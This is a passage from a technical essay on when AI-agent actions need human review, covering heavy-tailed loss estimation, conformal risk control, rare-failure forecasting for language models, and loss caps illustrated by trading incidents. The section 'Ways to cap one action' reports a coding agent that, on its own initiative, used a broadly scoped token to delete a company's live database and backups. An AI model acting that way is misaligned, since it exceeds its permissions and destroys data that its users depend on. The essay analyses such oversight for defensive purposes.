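Weighting harms by their cost helps only if the test set contains the costly ones. In the running example, 37% of months have no harm in the low tier. If the company tested its two scores on such a month, Score A would flag all of the recorded loss and Score B would flag half of it. Money-weighted recall would then be higher for the wrong score, as ordinary recall is.

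The makers of the coding tool Cursor faced this shortage of bad cases when they built a classifier to decide which agent actions to block. Gomes and McPeak describe the process in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The team took about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, removed duplicates of common actions and labelled the remaining 6,122. The worst cases were too rare in normal use, so the team added synthetic ones in which the agent might read secrets, touch production data, follow untrusted instructions or cause large side effects.

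They had good reason to do so, because a random sample of 6,122 actions from the running example's low tier would have only about a 6% chance of containing any harmful action, and about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing one that cost more than $10 million. Removing duplicates also hides how common each kind of action is, so the set can't be used to estimate the probabilities needed to calculate an expected loss.

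Synthetic cases can test whether a classifier recognises dangers its designers thought of. They would have been little help with CrowdStrike's missing 21st input, which nobody had noticed. They also have no real cost or frequency. If a tester adds 100 invented disasters and values each at $10 million, they will outweigh every real harm in the set, and money-weighted recall will mostly measure how well the classifier handles the invented cases.

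The company can still work out how often a large harm would have to occur to change its choice. Score B flags five fewer of the smaller harms each month, which lets through another $80,000 of loss that reviewers would have stopped. Catching a $500,000 harm would prevent $400,000 of loss, so Score B is the better choice if such a harm would otherwise occur more than once every five months. For a $10 million harm, once every eight years would be enough.

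## Estimating rare harm below the threshold

To apply the review rule, a company must know how often its unreviewed actions do harm and how much each harm costs. It has little data on either in the low tier, because the largest harms may be decades apart and nobody examines most of the actions. The average of the recorded losses also usually underestimates the true average.

### What a clean record rules out

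Suppose that every action has the same small probability p of causing a certain kind of harm. The chance that N independent actions cause none is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. After N actions without such a harm, the 95% upper bound on its probability is therefore

p ≤ 3/N.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In the running example, a year of 1.2 million low-tier actions without a loss of $10 million or more shows only that such losses probably happen less than once in 400,000 actions. At $10 million each, the expected loss could still be as high as $25 per action, five times the break-even harm. Lowering that bound to $5 would take 6 million actions without such a loss, or five years. This calculation assumes that every such loss is exactly $10 million. At α = 1.25, losses above that level average $50 million, and the company would need 25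 years without one.

The bound is so loose because years without a $10 million loss are common whether or not review is worthwhile. They make up 99.9% of years at α = 2, where reviewing the low tier costs more than it saves, and 93% at α = 1.1, where it saves more than it costs. If the two values of α were considered equally likely beforehand, one such year would raise the probability of α = 2, the lighter tail, from 50% to only 52%.

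The rule also assumes that p stays the same. A new model, tool or set of instructions can change p, so the count should restart whenever one is introduced. If the company replaces its agent's model every six months, it never sees more than 600,000 actions from one model, and the bound never falls below $50.

Tests before release are usually much smaller. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which is typical in scale, collected 9,000 responses per model across 90 prompts and multiplied each failure rate by the expected volume of use to forecast incidents. Even if the 9,000 responses were independent, a model with no failures in the test could still have a failure rate of 1 in 3,000, or about 33 failures in a month of 100,000 actions. The forecasts also depended on the definition of failure, and broader definitions included gibberish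 and any failure to refuse.

Testing usually reveals some failures, however. Developers fix them and want to know how likely the next run is to fail in a new way. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this probability that holds however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops.

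Their method imagines a gambler who bets that no new kind of failure will appear. To test whether the probability of a new kind could be as high as u, the method multiplies the gambler's money after each run by

1 + λ(u − X),

where X is 1 if the run fails in a new way and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the true probability is u or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the money by 20. The method can therefore rule out any u at which the gambler would have become that rich. With λ = 1 and no failures at all, this takes about 3/u runs, which is the rule of three again. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so that it still works after failures.

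On records of real coding-agent sessions, Li and colleagues' method gave tighter bounds than the classic Good–Turing method, even when they didn't correct Good–Turing for repeated checking. But their bound covers only the probability of a new kind of failure, not how much harm it would do. A developer who stopped testing once the bound reached 1 in 1,000 could still see up to 100 new failures in a month of 100,000 actions, and any of them could cause severe harm.

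### Why the average recorded loss is usually too low

A company can average the harms it has suffered, but with a heavy tail that average is usually below the true mean. Suppose actions in the low tier cause harm twelve times in a year. In half of such years, no harm exceeds about $1 million, and the average is only about $230,000. The company would then estimate an expected loss of $2.30 per action and decide against review, although the true expected loss is $5. The average reaches the true mean of $500,000 in fewer than one such year in five.

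The sample mean is still correct on average, because a few years with enormous losses offset the low estimates from other years. That is little help to a company with only one or two years of records. Even a record of 100 harms, which takes more than eight years to collect, has an even chance of containing no harm above $5.3 million, and harms above that size account for 37% of the expected loss.

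When losses are heavy-tailed, collecting more data reduces the estimation error slowly. For losses with finite variance, the error of an average shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) cites a slower rate for learning from heavy-tailed losses, n^(−λ/(1+λ)), where the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + λ must be finite. At α = 1.25, λ has to be below 0.25, so the error shrinks roughly as n^(−0.2), and halving it takes about 32 times as much data.

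### Estimating the tail from a few harms

The company can estimate the tail index α and calculate the mean loss from it, instead of averaging the losses. The Hill estimator, which one of the cyber studies used, averages ln(X/u) over the k harms X that exceed a chosen level u, then takes the reciprocal. This works because, under the Pareto law, ln(X/u) has a mean of 1/α for those harms.

Suppose the company has recorded harms of $110,000, $130,000, $170,000, $260,000 and $900,000, and u is $100,000. The logarithms of the harms divided by u are 0.10, 0.26, 0.53, 0.96 and 2.20, and they average 0.81. The estimate of α is therefore 1.24, and the implied mean harm is about $520,000. If the largest harm had been $3 million instead, the estimate would be 0.95 and the implied mean would be infinite.

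The standard error of the estimate is about α/√k, so after a year with 12 harms the company would report a tail index of 1.25 ± 0.36, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 1.96. That interval covers most of the range in published loss records, so a year of the company's own data would hardly narrow the range. Reducing the 95% margin to 0.15 would take about 267 harms, or 22 years. Even then, the interval would run from 1.10 to 1.40, and the expected loss per action could be anywhere from $3.50 to $11, a range that includes the break-even harm.

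u should be high enough to exclude ordinary harms, which don't follow the tail's distribution, but low enough to leave sufficient data for the estimate. Analysts often plot the estimate against k and look for a range where it stays level, but with only a dozen harms there may be no such range.

Peaks over threshold, the method Moscadelli used for bank losses, makes a weaker assumption about the shape of the tail. It uses the excess of each harm over u, Y = X − u.

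1. Choose u and record the share of all actions, q, that cause a harm above it.
2. Subtract u from each of those harms.
3. Find the values of σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most likely under the generalized Pareto law, P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). Here σ sets the scale and ξ is 1/α.
4. If ξ is below 1, calculate the expected loss per action from harms above u, which is q × (u + σ/(1 − ξ)).
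5. Repeat with a higher u and check that ξ stays roughly the same.

In the running example, the true values are u = $100,000, q = 1 in 100,000, σ = $80,000 and ξ = 0.8. The average harm is then $100,000 + $80,000/0.2, or $500,000, and the expected loss is $5 per action.

Fitting σ as well as ξ makes the estimate of ξ less certain. Its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.52 after 12 harms, compared with 0.23 for the Hill estimator, so peaks over threshold needs about five times as many harms for the same precision. It is still the safer choice when the analyst has plenty of data and doubts that the Pareto law holds exactly above u.

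### Harms that nobody looks for

Both methods need a complete list of the harms above u, but nobody reviews actions in the low tier, so the company learns that one did harm only if someone notices. Someone will notice a deleted production database within minutes, but may never notice a customer record sent to the wrong recipient or a permission left open for months.

This is the *selective labels* problem, in which whether the company learns an action's outcome depends on an earlier decision, here the decision to review. It affects the high tier too, because when a reviewer blocks an action, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. A company that trains its next risk score on reviewed actions will therefore learn mostly about actions that the old score rated as high-risk. If the old score missed a kind of harm, the new one probably will too.

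Reviewing a random sample of low-tier actions is the obvious remedy, but it is slow to find harm this rare. In the running example, reviewing 1% of the tier means 1,000 reviews a month at a cost of $4,000. Since 1 action in 100,000 is harmful, the sample will include a harmful action about once every 100 months. A reviewer who recognises 80% of harmful actions would find one about every ten years, at a cost of about $500,000.

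A clean sample is even weaker evidence of safety than a clean record. If the company examined 12,000 actions over a year and found no harm, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of harm at 1 in 4,000. At an average of $500,000 per harm, the expected loss could still be as high as $125 per action. The sample is more useful for estimating how often low-tier actions break the company's policies or nearly cause harm, because such events are far more common.

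### Sampling by possible loss

The company can get more from 1,000 reviews by reviewing the actions that could do the most damage. For many actions, it can estimate the possible loss in advance from the number of rows in a table, the amount of a payment or the number of machines a change will reach. Suppose 500 low-tier actions could each cost up to $10 million, and the other 99,500 could each cost up to $200,000.

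The company might sample actions in proportion to their possible loss. Each large action then has a 40% chance of review, and each of the others a 0.8% chance. To estimate the tier's total loss, the company divides each loss it finds by that action's chance of review and adds the results. Otherwise, the extra reviews of large actions would make the tier look more dangerous than it is.

Auditors often go further and examine every item above a certain size, then sample the rest. Hidiroglou (1986) worked out where to set that cut-off in surveys of very uneven populations to reach a required precision with the smallest sample. In the example, the company would review all 500 large actions and a random 500 of the others.

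| How the company chooses 1,000 actions | Chance of reviewing a large action | Chance of reviewing another action | A $5 million harm counts as | A $100,000 harm counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 1% | 1% | $500 million | $10 million |
| In proportion to possible loss | 40% | 0.8% | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Every large action, others at random | 100% | 0.5% | $5 million | $20 million |

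If every action is equally likely to be sampled, a single $5 million harm would add $500 million to that month's estimated loss if it were sampled and nothing if it were missed. The other two designs give much steadier estimates. They are also 40 to 100 times as likely to find a harmful action among the large actions, though slightly less likely to find one among the rest.

The weak point of sampling in proportion to possible loss is the estimate of that loss. If an action rated at $200,000 did $5 million of harm, this method would count it as more than $600 million. Such underestimates can happen when harm spreads through connections nobody knew about. A company should therefore choose part of its sample at random, regardless of estimated loss, and treat any harm above its supposed maximum as a sign that its estimates are wrong.

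Researchers who test language models face a similar choice about how to allocate a fixed testing budget. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) presents a method that uses the results of a few runs per prompt, and similarities between prompts, to select which prompts to run many more times. The method ranks prompts without first estimating each one's probability of failure, because doing so would use up much of the budget.

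### Conformal risk control

The methods so far estimate the loss and leave the company to set a threshold. Conformal risk control sets the threshold directly and guarantees an upper limit on expected loss, without assuming a particular shape for the tail. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as an extension of a technique for measuring a model's uncertainty.

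1. Collect n past actions with their risk scores and establish how much harm each does if it runs.
2. Choose a target for the expected loss per action, and let B be the loss cap.
3. For each possible threshold t, add up the losses from the actions that would have run without review, plus any losses that reviewers would have missed. Call the total S(t).
4. Calculate (S(t) + B)/(n + 1).
5. Choose the highest threshold at which this figure is no more than the target.

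The extra B stands in for the next action's loss, which nobody knows yet. If the company knew that loss, it could choose a threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses met the target. Since the next action is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss would meet the target too. Using B, the worst possible loss, instead can only make the threshold stricter.

The guarantee holds if losses have an upper limit, raising the threshold never reduces the loss from any action, and past and future actions are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Exchangeability fails when the model or the kind of task is new, or when the calibration set is made up of whichever actions people happened to examine. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also specifies that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future actions.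 A company with an unlucky set can end up with a threshold that is too lenient.

For rare, expensive harms, the main obstacle is the term B/(n + 1). If the largest loss, B, is $10 million and the target is $5 per action, the company needs at least 2 million labelled actions, even if none of them caused harm. At $4 each, the labels would cost $8 million, more than the low tier loses in a year. Two million would not be enough for the running example's low tier, which loses about $3.74 per action with every harm capped at $10 million. That leaves $1.26 of the target for B/(n + 1), so the company would need about 8 million labelled actions, or more than six years of traffic, to justify leaving the tier unreviewed.

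Other applications need far less data because their losses are on a different scale. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses the method to decide when a language model should answer alone and when it should hand over to a more cautious model or a person, and needs only a few hundred examples. With losses between 0 and 1 and 400 examples, the extra term is only about 0.0025, but if a loss of 1 stood for $10 million, the term would be $25,000 per action.

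*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to improve any valid method of this kind, but it still assumes bounded losses and exchangeable data. Lowering B helps more. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) lets B vary with the threshold, so a company could use a smaller B if the actions below a given threshold can't do as much damage. Lowering B to $100,000 reduces the minimum number of labelled actions from 2 million to 20,000, about six days of low-tier traffic.

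### Guarantees for the worst cases

Several recent extensions control conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases, instead of the overall average. Yeh and colleagues do this by replacing each loss L with

t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − δ),

where 1 − δ is the share of cases that count as the worst, and t is a fixed level that the company chooses without looking at the calibration data. The same replacement applies to B, so for the worst 1% of cases the extra term becomes about 100 times as large. The method still needs bounded losses and exchangeable data, although for this measure it lets some losses rise with the threshold while others fall.

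The measure adds no information beyond the average loss when the company applies it to the worst 1% of single low-tier actions. Only 1 action in 100,000 does harm, so the worst 1% include all of the harm, and their average loss is 100 times the overall average. The company would have to look at fewer than the worst 1 in 100,000 actions to separate severe harms from ordinary ones. It could apply the measure to monthly totals instead, but would get only 12 data points a year.

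Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, cover a wider family of measures, including any weighted average of the loss's quantiles. They tune a cut-off on a machine's toxicity score so that human ratings of a model's responses stay within a limit. Their main guarantee holds only as the sample grows large, and it assumes independent prompts and bounded ratings. They also describe a more cautious method that bounds the error in the estimated frequency of losses at every size at once. The margin of error is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is now the accepted chance of failure. With δ at 5% and a margin of 1 in 100,000, the low tier would need about 18 billion labelled actions.

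*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, a 2026 paper by largely the same team, drops the assumption that the future resembles the past. Its method adjusts the threshold after every action, and the paper proves that the average of the worst losses will approach the target even if an adversary chooses the losses. The proven limit on the excess over the target shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of actions. For the worst 1% of cases, with losses scaled from 0 to 1, the main part of that limit is about 2,550/√T. This stays above 1, the largest possible loss, until T passes 6.5 million, so the low tier would get no guarantee for the first five years. The method may do much better than its worst case, but it needs the loss from every action, and the company can't observe losses from actions nobody examines.

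All these guarantees require an upper limit on the loss. According to *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, comparable guarantees for learning with heavy-tailed losses are largely an open problem.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

A developer can collect data on an AI agent by running it on the same task thousands of times, which nobody can do with a bank or a power station. Ordinary testing still misses a great deal. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development can become prominent once a model is in wide use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a failure triggered by 1 prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but 10 billion prompts in use would trigger it about 100 times.

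#### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such failures from how close a model comes to them in testing. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, which may be tiny even if the behaviour never appears. They convert p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is close to a straight line at the top end. The researchers fit this line and extend it. With 1,000 test queries, for example, they can read off the score that 1 query in 100,000 should exceed.

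The tests mainly used requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were within that range, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some errors must have been far larger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a lognormal model fitted to all the scores.

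These results have important limits. In most tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests, and both used the same distribution of queries. The researchers acknowledge that real users may change their behaviour in response to the model.

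Later evidence is less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to real user prompts labelled as toxic, and measured the chance that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the tests include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. When a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the tests, the forecast reflects only the safer kinds. This may explain why the earlier results were better, since Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for each substance in the same way.

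The proposed solution is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. This training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated grid with rare traps. Both settings were artificial, but the approach also improved forecasts on the toxic prompts, with only small changes to the model.

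#### Making rare failures common

Another approach is to make failures more frequent during testing and then correct the estimate, as the company does when it samples actions by possible loss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to create a less safe version that produces harmful responses much more often. They weight each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of responses sampled, estimates how often the original model would do harm. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated testing, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

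Their results also show that one test of one prompt is weak evidence that a model is safe. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but the model gave a harmful answer to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Rewording mattered even more. An innocent paraphrase of one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

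The method requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents its agent's model doesn't have. It also relies on another model to judge which responses are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested single responses from models that don't reason before answering, so it is unclear how well their estimates would apply to an agent that takes many steps.

Estimates of very small probabilities can also be too low or too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several estimation methods on small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods often found no examples and so gave an estimate of zero, while another tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how heavily the researchers penalised underestimates. For a company deciding whether to review an action, an overestimate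 is usually the less serious mistake.

All these forecasts cover only how often a model does something, but a company can combine them with its own estimate of the possible loss. If tests suggest that an agent will wrongly delete a $10 million table once in a million requests, the expected loss is $10 per request. But if the forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from $1 to $100. If the break-even harm is $5, such a forecast settles whether to review only when the estimated loss per request is below 50 cents or above $50.

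## Limiting single losses and runs of linked actions

A company that doesn't know its tail index can limit how much it can lose on one action, so that the index matters less, instead of relying on an estimate that could take decades. If this cap, M, is low enough, it can settle whether to review the low tier. But a cap on single actions does little when one fault repeats thousands of times, so the company also needs limits on totals.

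### The mean of a capped loss

Suppose that a harm that would have cost more than M costs exactly M instead. The mean is still the smallest harm plus the area under the tail, but the area now stops at M. Integrating (m/x)^α from m to M gives

mean = m[α − (m/M)^(α−1)]/(α − 1).

At α = 1 this formula divides zero by zero, and the integral gives m[1 + ln(M/m)].

With a cap of $10 million and α = 1.25, (m/M)^(α−1) is about 0.316, and the mean harm falls from $500,000 to about $374,000. The expected loss from a low-tier action is then $3.74, so a review that stops 80% of harmful actions is worth $2.99. The table shows the value of reviewing one low-tier action, which must exceed $4 for the review to pay.

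| Tail index (α) | No cap | $10 million cap | $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.60 | $1.59 | $1.52 |
| 1.25 | $4.00 | $2.99 | $2.20 |
| 1.1 | $8.80 | $3.75 | $2.45 |
| 1 | Infinite | $4.48 | $2.64 |
| 0.7 | Infinite | $8.75 | $3.45 |

With a $10 million cap, the decision still depends on the tail index α, because review saves more than it costs only if α is below about 1.06. With a $1 million cap, review costs more than it saves at every α from 0.7 to 2, the range that loss records support, so the company can leave the tier unreviewed without knowing α. The same is true of any cap below about $1.4 million.

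At α = 1.25, reviewing the whole tier still leaves a 0.8% yearly chance of a single loss above $10 million. A $1 million cap lowers that chance to zero, provided the cap holds.

It is harder to decide how much the company should pay for the cap, because the loss it prevents depends on α. A $1 million cap prevents about $10,000 of loss a month at α = 2, $225,000 at α = 1.25 and $794,000 at α = 1.1. A company that doesn't know α therefore can't firmly estimate what a cap is worth, but many caps are cheap enough that it doesn't need to.

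### Ways to cap one action

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, who wrote that the agent encountered a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem on its own initiative. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Within nine seconds, PocketOS had lost the database and the backups on the same storage volume.

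Most risk scores would rate deleting a storage volume as dangerous, but there was no gateway between the agent and Railway to apply a score. PocketOS's losses therefore depended on the limits built into the systems around the agent.

#### Narrow permissions

The token could reach everything in PocketOS's Railway account. In Railway's own report on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also offered narrower tokens, including some that work only in one project and one environment. A token limited to the test environment could not have deleted the live database. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's screens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

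An analysis on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, is harsher on Railway. According to the analysis, PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains, but every Railway token allowed every operation. The two accounts conflict, though perhaps less than they seem to. The project and workspace tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, while the complaint is about which operations it can perform there.

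Narrow permissions take time to set up, and an agent that lacks a permission it needs will stop and wait for someone. Narrow permissions fail when the agent has access to a broader credential, as it did at PocketOS. A company that gives its agent a narrow token should therefore check which other tokens the agent can read.

#### Undo periods

When customers deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, Railway kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their minds. Deletions through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

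An undo period requires little more than two extra days of storage, but it is a problem where a company has to erase data promptly, such as personal records that a customer has asked it to delete. It fails if there is another way to take the same action that bypasses it. It also fails if nobody notices the damage within 48 hours, which is shorter than a weekend with a public holiday. A missing database is hard to overlook for that long, but a wrong value in one column could easily go unnoticed.

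#### Isolated backups

A backup limits the loss from a deletion to the work done since the last copy, plus the time to restore. PocketOS's volume backups didn't limit the loss because one command could destroy them along with the original. Techzine reported that the newest remaining restore point was months old and that customers' recent bookings had to be rebuilt by hand.

Railway recovered PocketOS's data, according to a post by Crane on 27 April cited in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Techzine had also wrongly reported that PocketOS could not fully recover it. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to the Mondaq article. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data centre failure, but Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the recovered data came from.

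PocketOS had not arranged that rescue, and other customers can't count on one. In *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked Railway to recover about a day of data that disappeared after a crash. Railway's automated assistant replied that the company could not recover it because the customer had not turned on backups beforehand. This seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's assurance that Railway keeps disaster-recovery copies of every customer's data, and the automated reply may be wrong.

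Isolated backups require storage and, more importantly, regular practice at restoring them. A company that has never restored a backup doesn't know how far its backups would limit a loss. Many companies seem to skip this practice. Ubuntu's website cites figures for early 2026 from Acronis, which sells backup software, in which only 18% of backup rules included monthly testing.

#### Spending limits

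A payment system can refuse any payment above a set amount. This is the easiest cap to state in money, and its main cost is having someone approve the legitimate payments above it. If an agent makes 50 such payments a month, reviewing them costs $200 in the running example. The cap fails if the agent can split one payment into several, or if nothing enforces it.

#### Staged release

A company can apply a change to 1% of its machines or accounts before the rest, so a fault that shows up early does about 1% of the damage. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both lacked this step for the changes behind their largest outages. Staging a change this way delays it, which can be dangerous when the change fixes a security hole. It also fails to catch faults that occur only under conditions absent from the first stage.

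#### When a cap fails

Any of these caps can fail. If a $1 million cap fails one time in ten, a low-tier action at α = 1.1 has an expected loss of 0.9 × $3.06 + 0.1 × $11, or about $3.85, so a $4 review still isn't worthwhile. At α = 1 or below, however, the expected loss is infinite again no matter how rarely the cap fails.

A second cap behind the first limits the loss when the first fails. If a $10 million cap always holds when the $1 million cap fails, a review is worth just under $4 ($3.98) even at α = 0.7. The two caps have to fail for different reasons. An undo period and an off-site backup are a good pair if no single credential can remove both.

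### When one fault repeats

Suppose an agent applies one instruction to 1,000 customer accounts, and the instruction has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong and losing $500 from every account. Each update has an expected loss of half a cent, a thousandth of the break-even harm, so no sensible threshold on single actions would send it to a reviewer. But if the instruction is wrong, all the updates go wrong together and the total loss is $500,000. The batch has an expected loss of $5, so one $4 review of the instruction breaks even. Reviewing the 1,000 updates separately would cost $4,000 and find the same mistake.

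When n actions depend on the same instruction, the company should therefore review that instruction if

n × L > c/d,

where L is the expected loss of each action. This requires knowing which actions share a cause, and a gateway that sees one action at a time has no way to tell. A cap on each action doesn't solve the problem either, because 1,000 actions capped at $1 million each can still lose $1 billion.

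#### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital's losses came from individually small orders. The trading firm used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what went wrong in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

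The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It had counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest the old function. In 2012, it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the signal that had switched on the old function. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code, and nobody checked the work.

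When the programme opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, somewhat more than the $440 million in Srivastava and Sah's case study.

The 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares and a loss of $115 each, so a size limit on single orders would have stopped them only if it were impractically low. A limit on the total position would have worked far better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have tripped within about a second. If losses had stayed in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost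 about $140,000.

Other safeguards also failed in ways that matter for agents. Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but the programme that used it started everywhere at once, so the staged installation did not expose the error. Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function there as well.

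The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight Capital, its first under a 2010 rule for firms with direct access to exchanges. The rule requires controls on single orders, on orders over a short period and on the firm's total exposure. Knight's controls on single orders could not have made up for the missing controls on orders over a short period and on total exposure.

#### Citigroup, 2022

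Citigroup's London trading business had stronger limits on single orders than Knight but still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

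A price feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1, and the field the trader checked displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. The system produced 711 warnings in one window, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" warnings that let the trader continue, and the trader overrode all of these. The whole basket also had a soft limit, but without the price feed it could only show that the value was missing.

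The hard limits, which a trader can't override, applied to each stock separately. They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion, but the average stock in the basket was worth about $1.27 billion, below the $2 billion limit, and orders worth $196 billion passed them. Later controls suspended most of those orders before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the basket, about 14 minutes after placing it. The loss was $48 million.

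Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013. At the time of the error, the limit was $4 billion, which would have stopped the whole basket. London adopted the same limit within two weeks and also cut its limit for each stock to $250 million. The per-stock limit alone would not have been enough, because 349 stocks just under it could still total $87 billion.

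One control that did operate was weaker than its designers had intended. It suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far. Staff had loosened the limit from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for two years.

A second UK regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, criticised Citigroup in its *Final Notice* (2024) for testing each system separately instead of following a trade through all of them. It also found that one monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

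The PRA describes an earlier incident that shows how easily people can get round a limit on single orders, even without bad intent. In May 2018, an exchange rejected a purchase because it exceeded €20 million, so staff split it into two smaller orders. Only the first reached the closing auction. The staff didn't know that the purchase was half of a matched pair, or that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price and cost the firm $2.7 million. An agent could get round a $100 refund limit in much the same way, by issuing ten refunds.

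### Errors that spread between actions

Knight's router repeated one fault, but an error can also change what happens next. An agent that writes a wrong figure into a record may base its later actions on that figure. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model this with a cost per action of

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

Here a is the share of actions that run without review, and c is the cost of a review. The expected harm of an unreviewed action is h when nearly all other actions are reviewed and h(1 + β) when none are, so β measures how strongly errors spread. In this model, reviewers catch every error, all actions are equally risky, and the expected harm per unreviewed action rises linearly with a.

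If β is zero, the company should review everything when h is above c and nothing when it is below. If errors spread, there can be a best point in between. Setting the slope of T to zero gives

a* = (c − h)/(2βh).

This is below 1, which means some review is worthwhile, when h is greater than c/(1 + 2β). At β = 1.5, a harm of just over a quarter of the review cost is enough. When the harm is 30% of the review cost, the company should review about 22% of actions, and at 80% it should review about 92%. Reviewing an action prevents more than that action's own harm, because it also protects the actions that would have built on the error.

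The model also works for reviewers who miss errors. If missed errors spread like unreviewed ones, the formulas still hold when c is replaced by the break-even harm, c/d, and a is redefined as the share of actions that run unreviewed or with their errors missed. For the low tier at α = 2, h is $2 and c/d is $5. With β = 1 and no review, the expected harm is $4 an action, still below the break-even harm. But reviewing about 31% of the tier minimizes the company's total cost, lowering it from $4 to about $3.88 an action.

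That saving is only about $12,500 a month. Halving β would save $100,000 without any review. The company could try to do this by having the agent start each task from verified records instead of its own earlier output.

Darapaneni and colleagues present the model as conceptual and acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters. The assumption of equal risk also makes review look less useful than it would be with a good risk score. Heavy tails are harder to include in the model because β multiplies the average harm but can't represent a single fault that runs for 45 minutes. The model is a good reason to suspect that a threshold for isolated actions is too high when actions build on each other, but a company can't use it to work out how much too high.

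### Setting limits on batches and rates

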